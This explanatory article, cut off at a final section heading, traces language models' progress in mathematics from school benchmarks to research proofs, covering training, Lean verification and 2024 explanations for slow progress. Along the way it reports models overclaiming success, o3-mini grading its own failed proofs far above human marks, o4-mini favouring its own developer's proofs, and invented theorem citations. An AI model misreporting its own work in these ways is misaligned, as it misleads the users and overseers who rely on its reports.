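# Language models and mathematics beyond school level: why they had little effect until 2025, and how that changed

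## Levels of mathematics, and how a language model's answer is checked

Companies have often advertised large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by their mathematical ability. In December 2024, *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*, a widely read position paper by Yang, Poesia and colleagues (2024), described the models' success as "mostly limited to high school math", no harder than the AIME, an American contest for strong secondary-school pupils. That was largely true at the time. The main exception was Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July, with proofs that a computer could check. It is false now. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, as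 Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

Several quite different kinds of problem lie between the AIME and the Riemann hypothesis.

### From word problems to new theory

The easiest level is grade-school word problems. A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 45 rolls; how many remain? Two steps of arithmetic give 27.

Competition problems need little more schooling than that, but they do need an idea. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and a question might ask for the last three digits of 7^2026. There is no need to multiply it out, because the last three digits of the powers of 7 repeat every 20 steps, so 7^2026 ends in 649, as 7^6 = 117,649 does. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly world contest for secondary-school pupils, sets six problems and requires full proofs. Its first problem,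 from 1959, asks for a proof that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) cannot be simplified for any whole number n. The proof takes one line once someone notices that 3(14n + 3) − 2(21n + 4) = 1, since any number that divides both top and bottom must also divide 1. Olympiad problems today are much harder.

University exercises require more knowledge and often less ingenuity. For example, one exercise is to show that a continuous function f from the interval [0, 1] to itself has a point where f(x) = x. A student who knows the intermediate value theorem can prove this by applying it to f(x) − x, which is at least zero at 0 and at most zero at 1. These levels don't form a single scale of difficulty, since a professor who would find this exercise easy may fail to solve a hard Olympiad problem. But each higher level requires more prior learning and has fewer worked examples to learn from.

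A lemma is a statement that mathematicians prove on the way to a larger theorem. In *First Proof* (February 2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions from their own research, most of them lemmas from bigger projects. They had a proof for each, about five pages or less, and had kept the proofs off the internet. One question concerns a network with a number at each point. Each link has a squared difference between the numbers at its two ends, and these are added up over all the links. A set S of points is "ε-light" if the links between points in S contribute at most a fraction ε of that total, whatever the numbers are. The question is whether there is a constant c > 0 such that every network, for every ε between 0 and 1, has an ε-light set containing at least a fraction cε of its points. A specialist can understand the question quickly, but the answer is not in any textbook.

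An open problem is one to which nobody has published an answer. For example, until August 2026 nobody had produced a 668-by-668 Hadamard matrix, a table of plus and minus ones in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Open problems vary enormously in difficulty, though. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) mentions Erdős Problem 397, one of the many questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. A model solved it in January 2026, and the result seemed new until people found that China had set the same question in a 2012 test to pick its Olympiad team.

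New theory has no answer key, even in principle. Abouzaid and colleagues think that most of the important work in modern research is finding the question and building a framework to answer it. Their example is the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved only after William Thurston had found a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented a dynamics that describes how such objects change. Their ten questions test only the last stage of research, when the question and the framework already exist.

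### How a language model learns mathematics

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token; the program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model that produce those probabilities. *Thinking Machines* (Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen, 2026) describes the usual stages of training, three of which matter most for mathematics.

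In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, which includes textbooks, papers and forum posts. According to Asperti and colleagues, this teaches it to imitate the patterns of human reasoning but does not require it to reason. Pretraining can also make later test scores misleading. If the text contained the test problems or their solutions, which is called contamination, a good score may only show that the model memorized them.

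The next stage is fine-tuning, which is more training of the same kind on problems paired with worked solutions. Yang and colleagues report that the model NuminaMath, which won a prize in July 2024 by solving 29 of 50 new secondary-school problems, used a set of 860,000 such pairs.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes attempts, a scorer rates them, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. The scorer may be a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer, or an automatic check, such as a comparison with the known answer. Researchers usually call the version with automatic checks "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR. In both versions, the score usually arrives only at the end of an attempt, so the model gets no direct information about which steps were good.

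Developers can also improve a trained model's answers by using more computation on each question. They can sample many attempts and keep the best, or have the model criticize and revise its own work. A reasoning model is trained to write out its working at length before it answers.

### Right numbers and right reasons

The questions about the baker's rolls and the powers of 7 are final-answer problems, which a program can easily check by comparing the model's number with a key. The 1959 Olympiad question is a proof problem, whose solution is an argument, and a reader has to check every step. Yang and colleagues observe that almost all AIME problems have numerical answers and that none of the Millennium Prize Problems do (these are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize). Final-answer problems can also be very hard. The test FrontierMath consists of questions that take specialists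 hours or days, and its designers made sure that each answer is a whole number or a symbolic expression, so that a program can grade it.

Grading only the final number can give full marks to bad reasoning. Suppose a model is asked for the largest value of xy, where x and y are not negative and add up to 10. It might write, "The problem treats x and y alike, so the maximum is at x = y = 5, and the answer is 25." The answer is right, but symmetry alone doesn't show that x = y gives a maximum. The same reasoning would give 50 as the largest value of x² + y², when 50 is actually the *smallest*; the largest is 100, at x = 10 and y = 0. A sound solution to the original question could use the fact that xy = 25 − (x − 5)², which can't exceed 25. Grading against an answer key gives both solutions full marks, and if the training reward also depends only on the number, training reinforces the bad reasoning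 along with the good.

How often this happens depends on the model. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites work by Nguyen and colleagues in which models' final answers were correct about 16 percentage points more often than their reasoning, though the paper's own tests found a smaller gap in the best and largest models. The models of 2025 were also poor at detecting their own failures. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) analyzed more than 1,700 incorrect solutions by language models. Only 114 included an admission that the model couldn't solve the problem, and 109 of those came from OpenAI's o3.

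Someone has to read the proofs, but experts are slow and scarce. A second language model, called a grader model, can read them cheaply, but graders miss errors too. Liu describes a number-theory manuscript that three leading AI systems of 2026 reviewed over twelve rounds without finding an error. OSVerify, a checking system that Liu helped to develop, then found one. This is a single case from an interested party, but it shows that when a good model finds no errors, that is far from a guarantee that the proof is correct.

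### Lean, and what a computer check guarantees

The alternative is to write the proof so exactly that checking it requires no judgment. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice, software does the checking. The most popular such software among mathematicians is Lean, which is both a language for writing formal proofs and a program that checks them. Leo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft.

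A very small example gives the flavor. Lean builds the natural numbers from zero and an operation `succ`, "the next number after". It then defines addition by two rules, which the Lean community's *The Natural Numbers and Induction in Lean* sets out:

- m + 0 = m
- m + succ n = succ (m + n)

To prove that n + 0 = n, there is nothing to do but cite the first rule. The whole proof is the word `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which tells Lean that the two sides are the same by definition:

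```lean
theorem plus_zero (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := rfl
```

The mirror image, 0 + n = n, looks just as obvious, but `rfl` fails. Both rules look at the second number in the sum, and here the second number is an unknown n, so neither rule applies. The proof needs induction:

```lean
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => exact congrArg Nat.succ ih
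```

The command `induction`, which is one of Lean's "tactics", replaces the goal with two smaller ones. The first is 0 + 0 = 0, which follows from the first rule. The second is 0 + succ k = succ k, for which Lean supplies the assumption `ih`, that 0 + k = k. The last line applies `succ` to both sides of this assumption, giving succ (0 + k) = succ k, and by the second rule the left side is the same as 0 + succ k. No goals remain, so Lean accepts the theorem. Without the last line, Lean would report an error.

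Mathlib is Lean's shared library, which new proofs can build on instead of starting from zero. Yang and colleagues counted 161,483 theorems in it in 2024, and Hales writes that by October 2026 it had nearly 300,000, in 2.5 million lines of code. Even with a library, formal proofs used to take a lot of human work. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of it. Autoformalization, in which an AI system translates ordinary mathematics into a formal language, became practical only in 2026.

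When Lean accepts a proof, the statement exactly as written follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports, no matter how long the proof is or how plausible it sounds. But the proof may rest on an unfinished piece, which Lean lets users mark with the word `sorry`, or on an extra axiom that someone added. A single command lists any of these. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats unreviewed AI-written code as potentially malicious. It recommends checking such code more strictly, by stating the theorem separately in a trusted file, confirming that the code proves precisely that statement, and running the proof through several independently written checkers. A flaw in Lean's logic, or a bug common to all the checkers, could still let a false proof through.

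The larger gap is one that no checker can close. Lean can't tell whether the formal statement is the one people had in mind. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a neat example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Take Fermat's Last Theorem to be the statement that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement. But its natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. (Lean would reject any attempt to prove it.)

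Anyone competent in Lean spots that slip at once, but real statements can be much harder to read. The company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean in October 2026. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them. Sometimes the Lean code released with a paper never states the paper's main result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers that same month, 290 of them with Lean code, and by the count on Xena this was true of around 38 of the 290. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code stated the main results, but a reader who saw only "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

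### Four meanings of "effect on mathematics"

People who argue about what language models have done for mathematics are often talking about different things.

Some refer to test scores, the share of a fixed set of problems that a model gets right. These scores are easy to compare from year to year, but contamination can inflate them. High marks on school problems may also be very weak evidence of research ability, as was clear in 2024.

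Others mean that a model has solved open problems. This is much stronger evidence, provided the problems really were open, because a model can't have memorized a solution that nobody has written. It also matters how many problems the model tried. Aletheia, a research system from Google DeepMind, solved four open Erdős problems on its own, but Liu notes that the study covered 700. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) addresses this by testing models on randomly sampled conjectures.

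A third meaning is use by mathematicians, which doesn't require a model to solve anything important. In early 2026 Abouzaid and colleagues listed such uses as searching the literature, checking manuscripts for errors, writing code and discussing ideas. By November *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) was offering instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model could use to verify their own papers in Lean. Buzzard, who introduced the piece, suspected that in 2024 he wouldn't have believed it.

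The last meaning is a gain in understanding, which many mathematicians care about most. Ju and Dong (2026) write in *AI for Mathematics* that the true value of a proof lies in the insights and tools it gives other mathematicians. A computer check supplies neither. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Mathematicians still have to explain the new ideas in it, and the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, whom Torres cites, expected them to accept the proof before anyone understood it.

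## Scores from school problems to research problems, 2020 to early 2025

By early 2021, larger language models were solving most of the text-based tests that researchers had written for them, but mathematics was an exception. For *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues collected 12,500 final-answer problems from American secondary-school contests, including the AIME, and kept 5,000 for testing. In one problem, the solver must count the different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow ones. There are seven, one with two yellows and six with two different colors.

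The best model scored 6.9%. Size hardly seemed to help. A GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, beat GPT-3 with 175 billion, although the smaller model had extra training on millions of exercises. Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 of the problems to university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A doctoral student in computer science who didn't like mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time IMO gold medalist got 18. If the trend at the time had continued, a model would have needed about 10^35 parameters to reach even 40%, so Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that progress would take new algorithms.

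*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced a much easier benchmark, GSM8K, that October. It has about 8,500 word problems, 1,000 of them for testing, and each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the solver has to work out how many each person gets (six). A bright 13-year-old should be able to solve all of the problems. GPT-3 scored 35% after fine-tuning on the training problems, according to *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022).

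Cobbe and colleagues raised this to 55% by training a second model, a "verifier", to estimate the probability that a solution is right. GPT-3 wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the program returned the one that the verifier rated highest. In tests with a smaller model, however, the score began to fall beyond about 400 solutions per problem, probably because such a large search turned up wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly.

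### Written-out working, majority votes and Python

Three simple techniques produced much of the rise in these scores. The simplest was to have the model write out its working before it answered. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples before each question, without changing the model. Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM solved 56.9% of GSM8K with these examples, up from 17.9% when the examples gave only answers.

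The steps themselves mattered, and they had to come before the answer, where the model could use them in predicting it. To test whether the extra text helped simply by giving the model more computation, Wei and colleagues had it write a row of dots in place of the working, and it scored about the same as with no working. Putting the working after the answer didn't help either. The steps also had to be good, and small models rarely produced good ones. Asked how many 6-inch pieces Tracy gets from a 4-foot wire, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The largest PaLM model converted the wire to 48 inches, divided by 6, and got 8.

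The next technique was to ask a model the same question many times and take a majority vote. Suppose a model tries the wire question five times and answers 8, 24, 8, 42 and 8. It got 24 by multiplying 4 by 6, and 42 by subtracting 6 from 48. Because these mistakes led to different answers while the correct attempts all gave 8, 8 wins the vote.

Voting can raise accuracy a lot even for a model that is usually wrong. If a model gets the right answer on 40% of attempts, and each of six wrong answers comes up 10% of the time, a vote over 40 independent attempts picks the right answer about 99 times in 100. If one mistake is more common than the right answer, voting makes things worse. With 40 attempts per question, Wang and colleagues raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. They pointed out that the method needs answers that come from a fixed set. Two correct proofs of the same theorem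 rarely match line for line, so a program can't tally them as it would numerical answers.

Google's Minerva combined both techniques with better training data. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) trained PaLM further on 38.5 billion tokens from mathematical web pages and scientific papers. PaLM had scored 8.8% on MATH. Minerva scored 33.6% with one attempt per problem and 50.3% with a vote over 64 attempts, so the new training contributed more than the vote did. Minerva also scored 78.5% on GSM8K with a vote. A model with about 5 × 10^11 parameters had passed 40% on MATH only fifteen months after the estimate that this would take 10^35 parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues had been right that greater size alone wouldn't achieve this, but it took only better data and a few simple techniques.

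Lewkowycz and colleagues read 100 solutions by a smaller version of Minerva and estimated that about 8% of its correct answers rested on wrong or incomplete reasoning. On the hardest problems in MATH, the share was 30%.

Minerva also had no calculator. It got more than 80% of 10-digit additions right, but its accuracy fell steeply as the numbers grew longer. The remedy was to let the model write short programs, then run them and add the output to the text the model continues from. The earlier question about the last three digits of 7^2026 takes one line of Python: `pow(7, 2026, 1000)` returns 649. The model no longer has to use the fact that the powers repeat every 20 steps. This helps in contests, but a right answer may not show whether the model found the idea the question was meant to test.

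### NuminaMath's 29 out of 50

NuminaMath, which won the first progress prize of the AI Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, combined all of these techniques. The competition was for models that anyone can download. It attracted 1,161 teams, according to ANP's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina*, and the winners received $131,072. The 50 deciding problems were new and hidden from the entrants. They had whole-number answers and were about as hard as the AIME or somewhat easier. Each entry had nine hours to solve them on one or two aging graphics processors.

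Hugging Face's *How NuminaMath Won the 1st AIMO Progress Prize* (2024) describes the recipe. The team started from a model with only 7 billion parameters and fine-tuned it in two stages:

1. They trained it on several hundred thousand problems with written-out solutions, mostly from exam papers and discussion forums.
2. They took about 60,000 problems, had GPT-4 write solutions that mixed prose with Python programs, threw away those with a wrong final answer, and trained the model on the rest.

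In the contest, NuminaMath made 48 attempts at each problem. In each attempt it could write and run code up to four times, using any error messages to fix bugs. It then chose its answer by majority vote across the attempts.

Using Python improved the results a great deal. After the first stage alone, the team's best result was 8 out of 50 on the competition's practice problems, even with a vote over 32 attempts. The finished system solved 29 out of 50 on the hidden set. MATH gives a cleaner comparison: the second stage raised the model's score from 56.3% to 68.2%. That was close to the scores of much larger commercial models working without running code, 71.1% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 76.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The team also tried reinforcement learning but dropped it after seeing no significant gain, though other groups soon did far better with it.

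### University mathematics

Scores at university level were much lower, although the evidence from these years is thin. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested Minerva on 272 problems from MIT's free online courses, in subjects from differential equations to special relativity. They chose only problems whose answers software could check, and left out proofs. Minerva solved 17.6% with one attempt and 30.8% by majority vote over many attempts. Its majority-vote score on MATH was 50.3%.

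In *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT* (2023), Frieder and colleagues tried to cover more of what mathematicians do. Their question collection, GHOSTS, runs from elementary arithmetic through undergraduate and graduate exercises to Olympiad problems. Besides calculating, the model has to state known facts, prove theorems, complete unfinished proofs, and name a mathematical object from a description of its properties. *Mathematics and Machine Creativity*, a December 2024 survey by Liang, Zhang and colleagues, cites the paper as one of two particularly critical of language models' mathematical reasoning.

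In *MathSight* (2025), Wang, Cui and colleagues tested models on 661 university problems with diagrams, taken from a company's unpublished documents. More than 600 of the problems were at graduate level. They scored final answers, except on 30 proof problems. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o got 36.9%, less than half its score on MATH.

This number may be misleading, however. More than four-fifths of the problems were calculus, so it is weak evidence of ability in algebra or topology. And a model with just 3 billion parameters scored 33.7% on the same test, while GPT-5, from 2025, scored only 45.4%. The three models probably differed more in ability than in score, because the test is poor at separating strong models from weak ones.

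### Written proofs at the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

Apart from GHOSTS, these tests mostly scored final answers. In March 2025, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT graded complete proofs instead. Their paper, *Proof or Bluff?*, used the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), for which students qualify partly through the AIME. They tested the first models within hours of the problems' publication, so those models could not have seen the solutions in training.

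Each model tried each problem four times, with instructions to write a thorough proof and skip no important steps. The four graders had each competed in the IMO for their country or reached the last stage of team selection. They practiced on three problems from the year before. The contest publishes no official grading scheme, so the group wrote its own from solutions on a popular forum, after checking that they were correct. Two graders independently marked each proof out of 7 points, with partial credit for real progress. They didn't know which model had written which proof, except for five models that the group added later.

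A perfect total was 42 points. None of the first six models averaged more than 2.0. OpenAI's o1-pro, which cost $228 to run on the test, got 1.2, and its o3-mini got 0.9. The models added later included some much better ones:

| Model | Average score out of 42 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 |
| o3 | 9.1 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 |

Most of the points came from Problems 1 and 4, the two easiest. Six problems were enough to separate the top four models from most of the others, but too few to rank those four.

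Problem 5 is a good illustration of the difference between an answer and a proof. Write C(n, i) for the number of ways to choose i things from n. The task is to find every positive whole number k for which

(C(n, 0)^k + C(n, 1)^k + … + C(n, n)^k) / (n + 1)

is a whole number for all positive n. With n = 2, this is (1 + 2^k + 1)/3, which is whole only when k is even. That rules out odd k, and a few more trials suggest that every even k works. This is the correct answer, and a contestant can guess it in minutes. The hard part is to prove that no even k ever fails. On an answer-only test the guess would have earned full marks, but here no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7.

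The most common errors were in logic, while the algebra and arithmetic were mostly correct. On Problem 2, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 proved a claim for one case and then treated it as proved for all cases. o3-mini often called a step "trivial" when the whole proof depended on it. Other models checked a pattern for small numbers and assumed that it continued. On Problem 3, a game between Alice and Bob, most models tried to prove that Bob wins, when Alice does.

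Some mistakes looked like side effects of training on final-answer problems. Developers often tell models to put the final answer in a box so that a program can find it and assign the reward. On Problem 5, the model QwQ worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition, but then reasoned its way to a single number and boxed "2". Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to make a different mistake, citing theorems that the group could not find anywhere.

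These models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, like those in *The Open Proof Corpus*, whereas human contestants usually know when they haven't. Grading by models was also unreliable. The group gave o3-mini the grading scheme and a correct solution, then asked it to mark the proofs. It gave its own attempts 19.5 points out of 42, while the human graders had given them 0.9. The newer o4-mini came much closer to the human marks overall, but it favored proofs by OpenAI's models.

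Several of the same models did very well in contests that grade only the final answer. Petrov and colleagues describe Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini as scoring so high on the AIME, one such contest, that it could barely measure further improvement. On the USAMO, which requires proofs, the two models earned about 25% and 19% of the points. The USAMO is also harder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of requiring proofs.

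Easier proof problems help to separate the two. In early 2025, a former IMO silver medalist for Hungary reported in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* how o3-mini did on problems from KöMaL, a Hungarian school competition. In one problem, students had to decide whether a grasshopper can jump around on the positive whole numbers, landing on each exactly once, so that the lengths of its jumps also include every positive whole number exactly once. It can, and four ninth-graders and an eighth-grader had solved the problem the previous December. o3-mini got even the yes-or-no answer wrong every time. Overall it did about as well as the best eighth-grader in Hungary would, although OpenAI had reported that it could solve 32% of the research-level questions in FrontierMath.

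So difficulty can't be the whole explanation. But the tester had used the ordinary chat interface, with a few tries per problem. FrontierMath's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, replied that OpenAI had let the model reason for far longer than the public could, and that the model often used the extra time to catch its own mistakes. Its apparent inability to write proofs may have been partly due to too little reasoning time.

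### Scores at the end of 2024

The next table gives the best scores that these sources report for models from 2024. It leaves out AlphaProof, which wrote its proofs in Lean.

| Level | Test | Best score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school word problems | GSM8K | Close to the maximum (o1) | Liang and colleagues |
| School contests, final answers | MATH | 76.6% (GPT-4o in mid-2024; o1 later did better) | Hugging Face |
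| New school-contest problems, final answers | AI Mathematical Olympiad, hidden set | 58% (NuminaMath) | Hugging Face |
| University, final answers | MathSight | 36.9% (GPT-4o) | *MathSight* |
| Research level, final answers | FrontierMath | 25% (o3, announced but not yet released) | *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* |
| Olympiad, full proofs | USAMO 2025 | Under 5% (o1-pro and others, tested in 2025) | Petrov and colleagues |

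Contamination is most likely to have inflated the scores in the top two rows. GSM8K and MATH had been on the web since 2021, and Petrov and colleagues and a later survey, Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues' *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), warn about contamination. It is hard to say how much it mattered. Lewkowycz and colleagues found little sign of it in Minerva. They searched the training text for 100 MATH problems that the model had solved with high confidence and found none of them. When they changed the wording or the numbers in 20 other problems, accuracy showed no clear drop. But they checked only one model, in 2022, and later models trained on newer text, after the tests had been online for years.

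The other rows are safer because the problems were unpublished or newer than the models, though this isn't true of every USAMO score. DeepSeek released the May version of R1 about two months after the contest, so solutions already online could have contributed to its 12.6 points, the highest score in the study. Among models available before the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 10.3.

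## Reasons given in 2024 for the lack of progress in advanced mathematics

In a position paper published in December 2024, Yang and colleagues gave the fullest explanation of why language models did so much worse beyond school level. They thought the training method behind models like NuminaMath would run into trouble at higher levels, and that scaling it up wouldn't be enough. Other researchers blamed the way models reason, the way mathematicians publish, or mathematicians' slowness to use the tools. These explanations lead to different predictions, so the events of 2025 and 2026 can help decide between them.

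### Scarce solutions and no answer key

Every stage of the recipe needs data, and language models in general had improved steadily as developers increased model size and training data together. Developers could easily keep adding data for school mathematics, because exam papers and forums are full of solved problems and people can cheaply write more.

Training data is scarce in research mathematics. Exercises similar to counting pairs of marbles are plentiful online, but there is little or nothing similar to a question like the one about ε-light sets, and few people could write a solution. The shortage is worse for new kinds of problems, which by definition have few solved examples. Yang and colleagues added that by the time a field has abundant data, there may not be much new research left to do in it.

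*Data for Mathematical Copilots* (Frieder, Bayer and colleagues, 2024) listed the main collections for testing models on informal mathematics. Those at university level and above were tiny compared with NuminaMath's training set. The table also includes Mathlib as it stood in 2024.

| Collection | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath | School and contest problems with solutions | 860,000 |
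| TheoremQA | University-level questions with answers | 800 |
| GHOSTS | Mixed tasks, up to graduate level | 709 |
| NaturalProofs | Theorems with proofs, from textbooks and reference websites | 25,271 |
| Mathlib | Theorems with formal proofs | 161,483 |

NaturalProofs and Mathlib mostly hold established results, which are far from the questions that researchers are working on. Formal proofs were also scarce. One effort to gather them from six formal languages produced only 500 megabytes, orders of magnitude less than the Python code on GitHub. The pretraining data of models such as Minerva included research papers, so it did cover advanced mathematics, but it lacked a large supply of clearly stated research problems with complete solutions.

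The other half of the argument was that proofs have no answer key and are hard to check, even for experts. Mathematicians argued for years over a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers. Proofs by language models are especially hard to check. In The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*, Tao, a Fields medalist, describes flawed proofs that look perfect. He says the errors are subtle but, once found, "really stupid", and that no human would have made them.

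Researchers had hoped that models could check their own work, reasoning that checking a proof is easier than finding one. Yang and colleagues found the evidence mixed and noted a growing number of studies suggesting that models checked their work poorly without outside feedback. A few months later, o3-mini gave inflated marks to its own USAMO proofs, which is consistent with those studies.

Checking was probably the more basic of the two problems. If the scorer in reinforcement learning accepts plausible nonsense, training produces more of it. With a reliable checker, a model could try many problems and be trained on the proofs that passed, which would ease the shortage of human solutions. Yang and colleagues therefore recommended proof assistants such as Lean, citing AlphaProof as a success. They called formal reasoning "indispensable" for further progress.

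This diagnosis implies that models working only in ordinary language should stall above the level of the AIME, while systems that use a proof checker do better. Correct Olympiad or research proofs from a model that had never used Lean would be evidence against it. The diagnosis was still common in mid-2025, when *FMC* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave the same two reasons for turning to formal languages.

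### ResearchMath-14K: training on research problems

*RESEARCHMATH-14K* (Son, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested the data explanation by training models on research mathematics to see whether they improved. It used 14,056 problems from 1,233 papers, web pages and lists of open problems. One AI agent extracted the problems. Another added missing definitions, so that each problem made sense on its own, and searched later papers to see whether anyone had solved it.

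At least 59% of the problems were still open, so there were few solutions to learn from. Son and colleagues instead had two mid-sized models write 220,000 attempts, then removed those that gave up or seemed to rely on invented references, but did not filter for correctness. Two much stronger models judged a sample of the training attempts and rated only about 4% as correct.

Son and colleagues then trained three small models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, on these attempts. For comparison, they trained the same models on similar amounts of text from two existing datasets, DASD and Nemotron-SFT-Math-v4, which consist mainly of contest-style problems or other problems with checkable answers. The table gives the average change in score, in percentage points.

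| Training data | Olympiad-level tests | Graduate and research-level tests |
|---|---|---|
| ResearchMath | +6.9 | +2.1 |
| DASD | +9.5 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron-SFT-Math-v4 | +0.8 | −0.5 |

DASD helped a lot with contest problems but not at all with research-level ones. This supports the claim that school-level data, however plentiful, doesn't improve performance in advanced mathematics. Training on research problems did improve performance on research-level problems in all three models.

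But the gain was small, and the models still scored only about 7% to 11% on the harder tests, all of which graded final answers. On a separate test of proofs, a mixture of ResearchMath and DASD beat an equal amount of DASD alone by 5.7 points. The sets also differed in which models had written the solutions, so the choice of problems may not explain the whole difference.

The result also conflicts somewhat with Yang and colleagues' original argument that models needed *high-quality* data, because the models improved after training on attempts that were nearly all wrong. Son and colleagues suspect that even a failed attempt exposes a model to concepts and approaches that contest solutions rarely contain. So the subject of the training data matters, but the experiment can't show whether more data would have brought the best models of 2024 up to research level. That would have been hard to test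 in 2024, because the agents that built the dataset ran on models from 2026.

### Unpublished failures and intuition

Some mathematicians thought that the most useful data had never been written down. In a 2024 Scientific American interview, *AI Will Become Mathematicians’ ‘Co-Pilot’*, Tao said that all published mathematics is small compared with what language models train on. Published proofs are also condensed, and mathematicians share much of the intuition behind them in conversations, lectures and the supervision of students. They also publish only what worked, while Tao thought the precious data come from attempts that didn't quite work and that someone knew how to fix.

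Frieder and colleagues similarly complained that datasets pair a theorem with its finished proof and leave out the search for examples, the intermediate guesses and the analogies with other theorems. They proposed collecting "motivated proofs", an idea of the mathematician George Pólya from 1949, in which the author explains where each step came from.

One 1959 Olympiad problem, for example, asks for a proof that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) is irreducible for every natural number n. The usual proof just states that 3(14n + 3) − 2(21n + 4) = 1. A reader can check this in seconds without learning where the 3 and the 2 came from. A motivated proof would explain that they were chosen to eliminate n, since 14 × 3 and 21 × 2 are both 42 and the n terms cancel on subtraction. A model trained only on the usual proof has less to learn from.

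If the main obstacle was the lack of records of how mathematicians work, models should have remained poor at research until people began to keep them. The blog Computational Complexity (2025) doubted that even filming every conversation and saving every page of notes would be enough, because most breakthroughs happen in someone's head and the person can rarely explain how. It suggested that machines might instead have to learn as graduate students do, through repeated failure.

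Learning by trial and error would not require human records of failed attempts, since a model can produce its own. The small gains from ResearchMath's wrong attempts are weak evidence that this can work. If models became good at research this way, it would show that the missing records, however useful, were not necessary.

### Slow adoption by mathematicians

Models also had little effect because few mathematicians used them. Tao said the bottleneck in formal proof was "getting the humans to use it", not computing power. Lean took about half an hour to check one of his large projects, but writing another of his proofs in Lean would have taken him a month. Frieder and colleagues noted that mathematicians had never widely adopted earlier automatic provers such as Vampire and E either. They also considered GSM8K and MATH, the tests that AI companies cited most, largely irrelevant to mathematical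 practice. Liang and colleagues wrote that mathematicians might not follow the latest advances in AI, and that AI researchers often cared more about benchmark scores than about uses in research.

Slow adoption by mathematicians was probably more a result of the models' weakness than a cause of it. The models seem to have improved before enough mathematicians gave them a serious try. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), mathematicians who had dismissed the models as too error-prone started experimenting after seeing their results on Olympiad problems, and were surprised to find them useful for new work. Their earlier doubts had been reasonable. In the 2024 interview, Tao said that a model asked for connections between fields might make ten suggestions, of which nine were rubbish.

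### Pattern matching instead of reasoning

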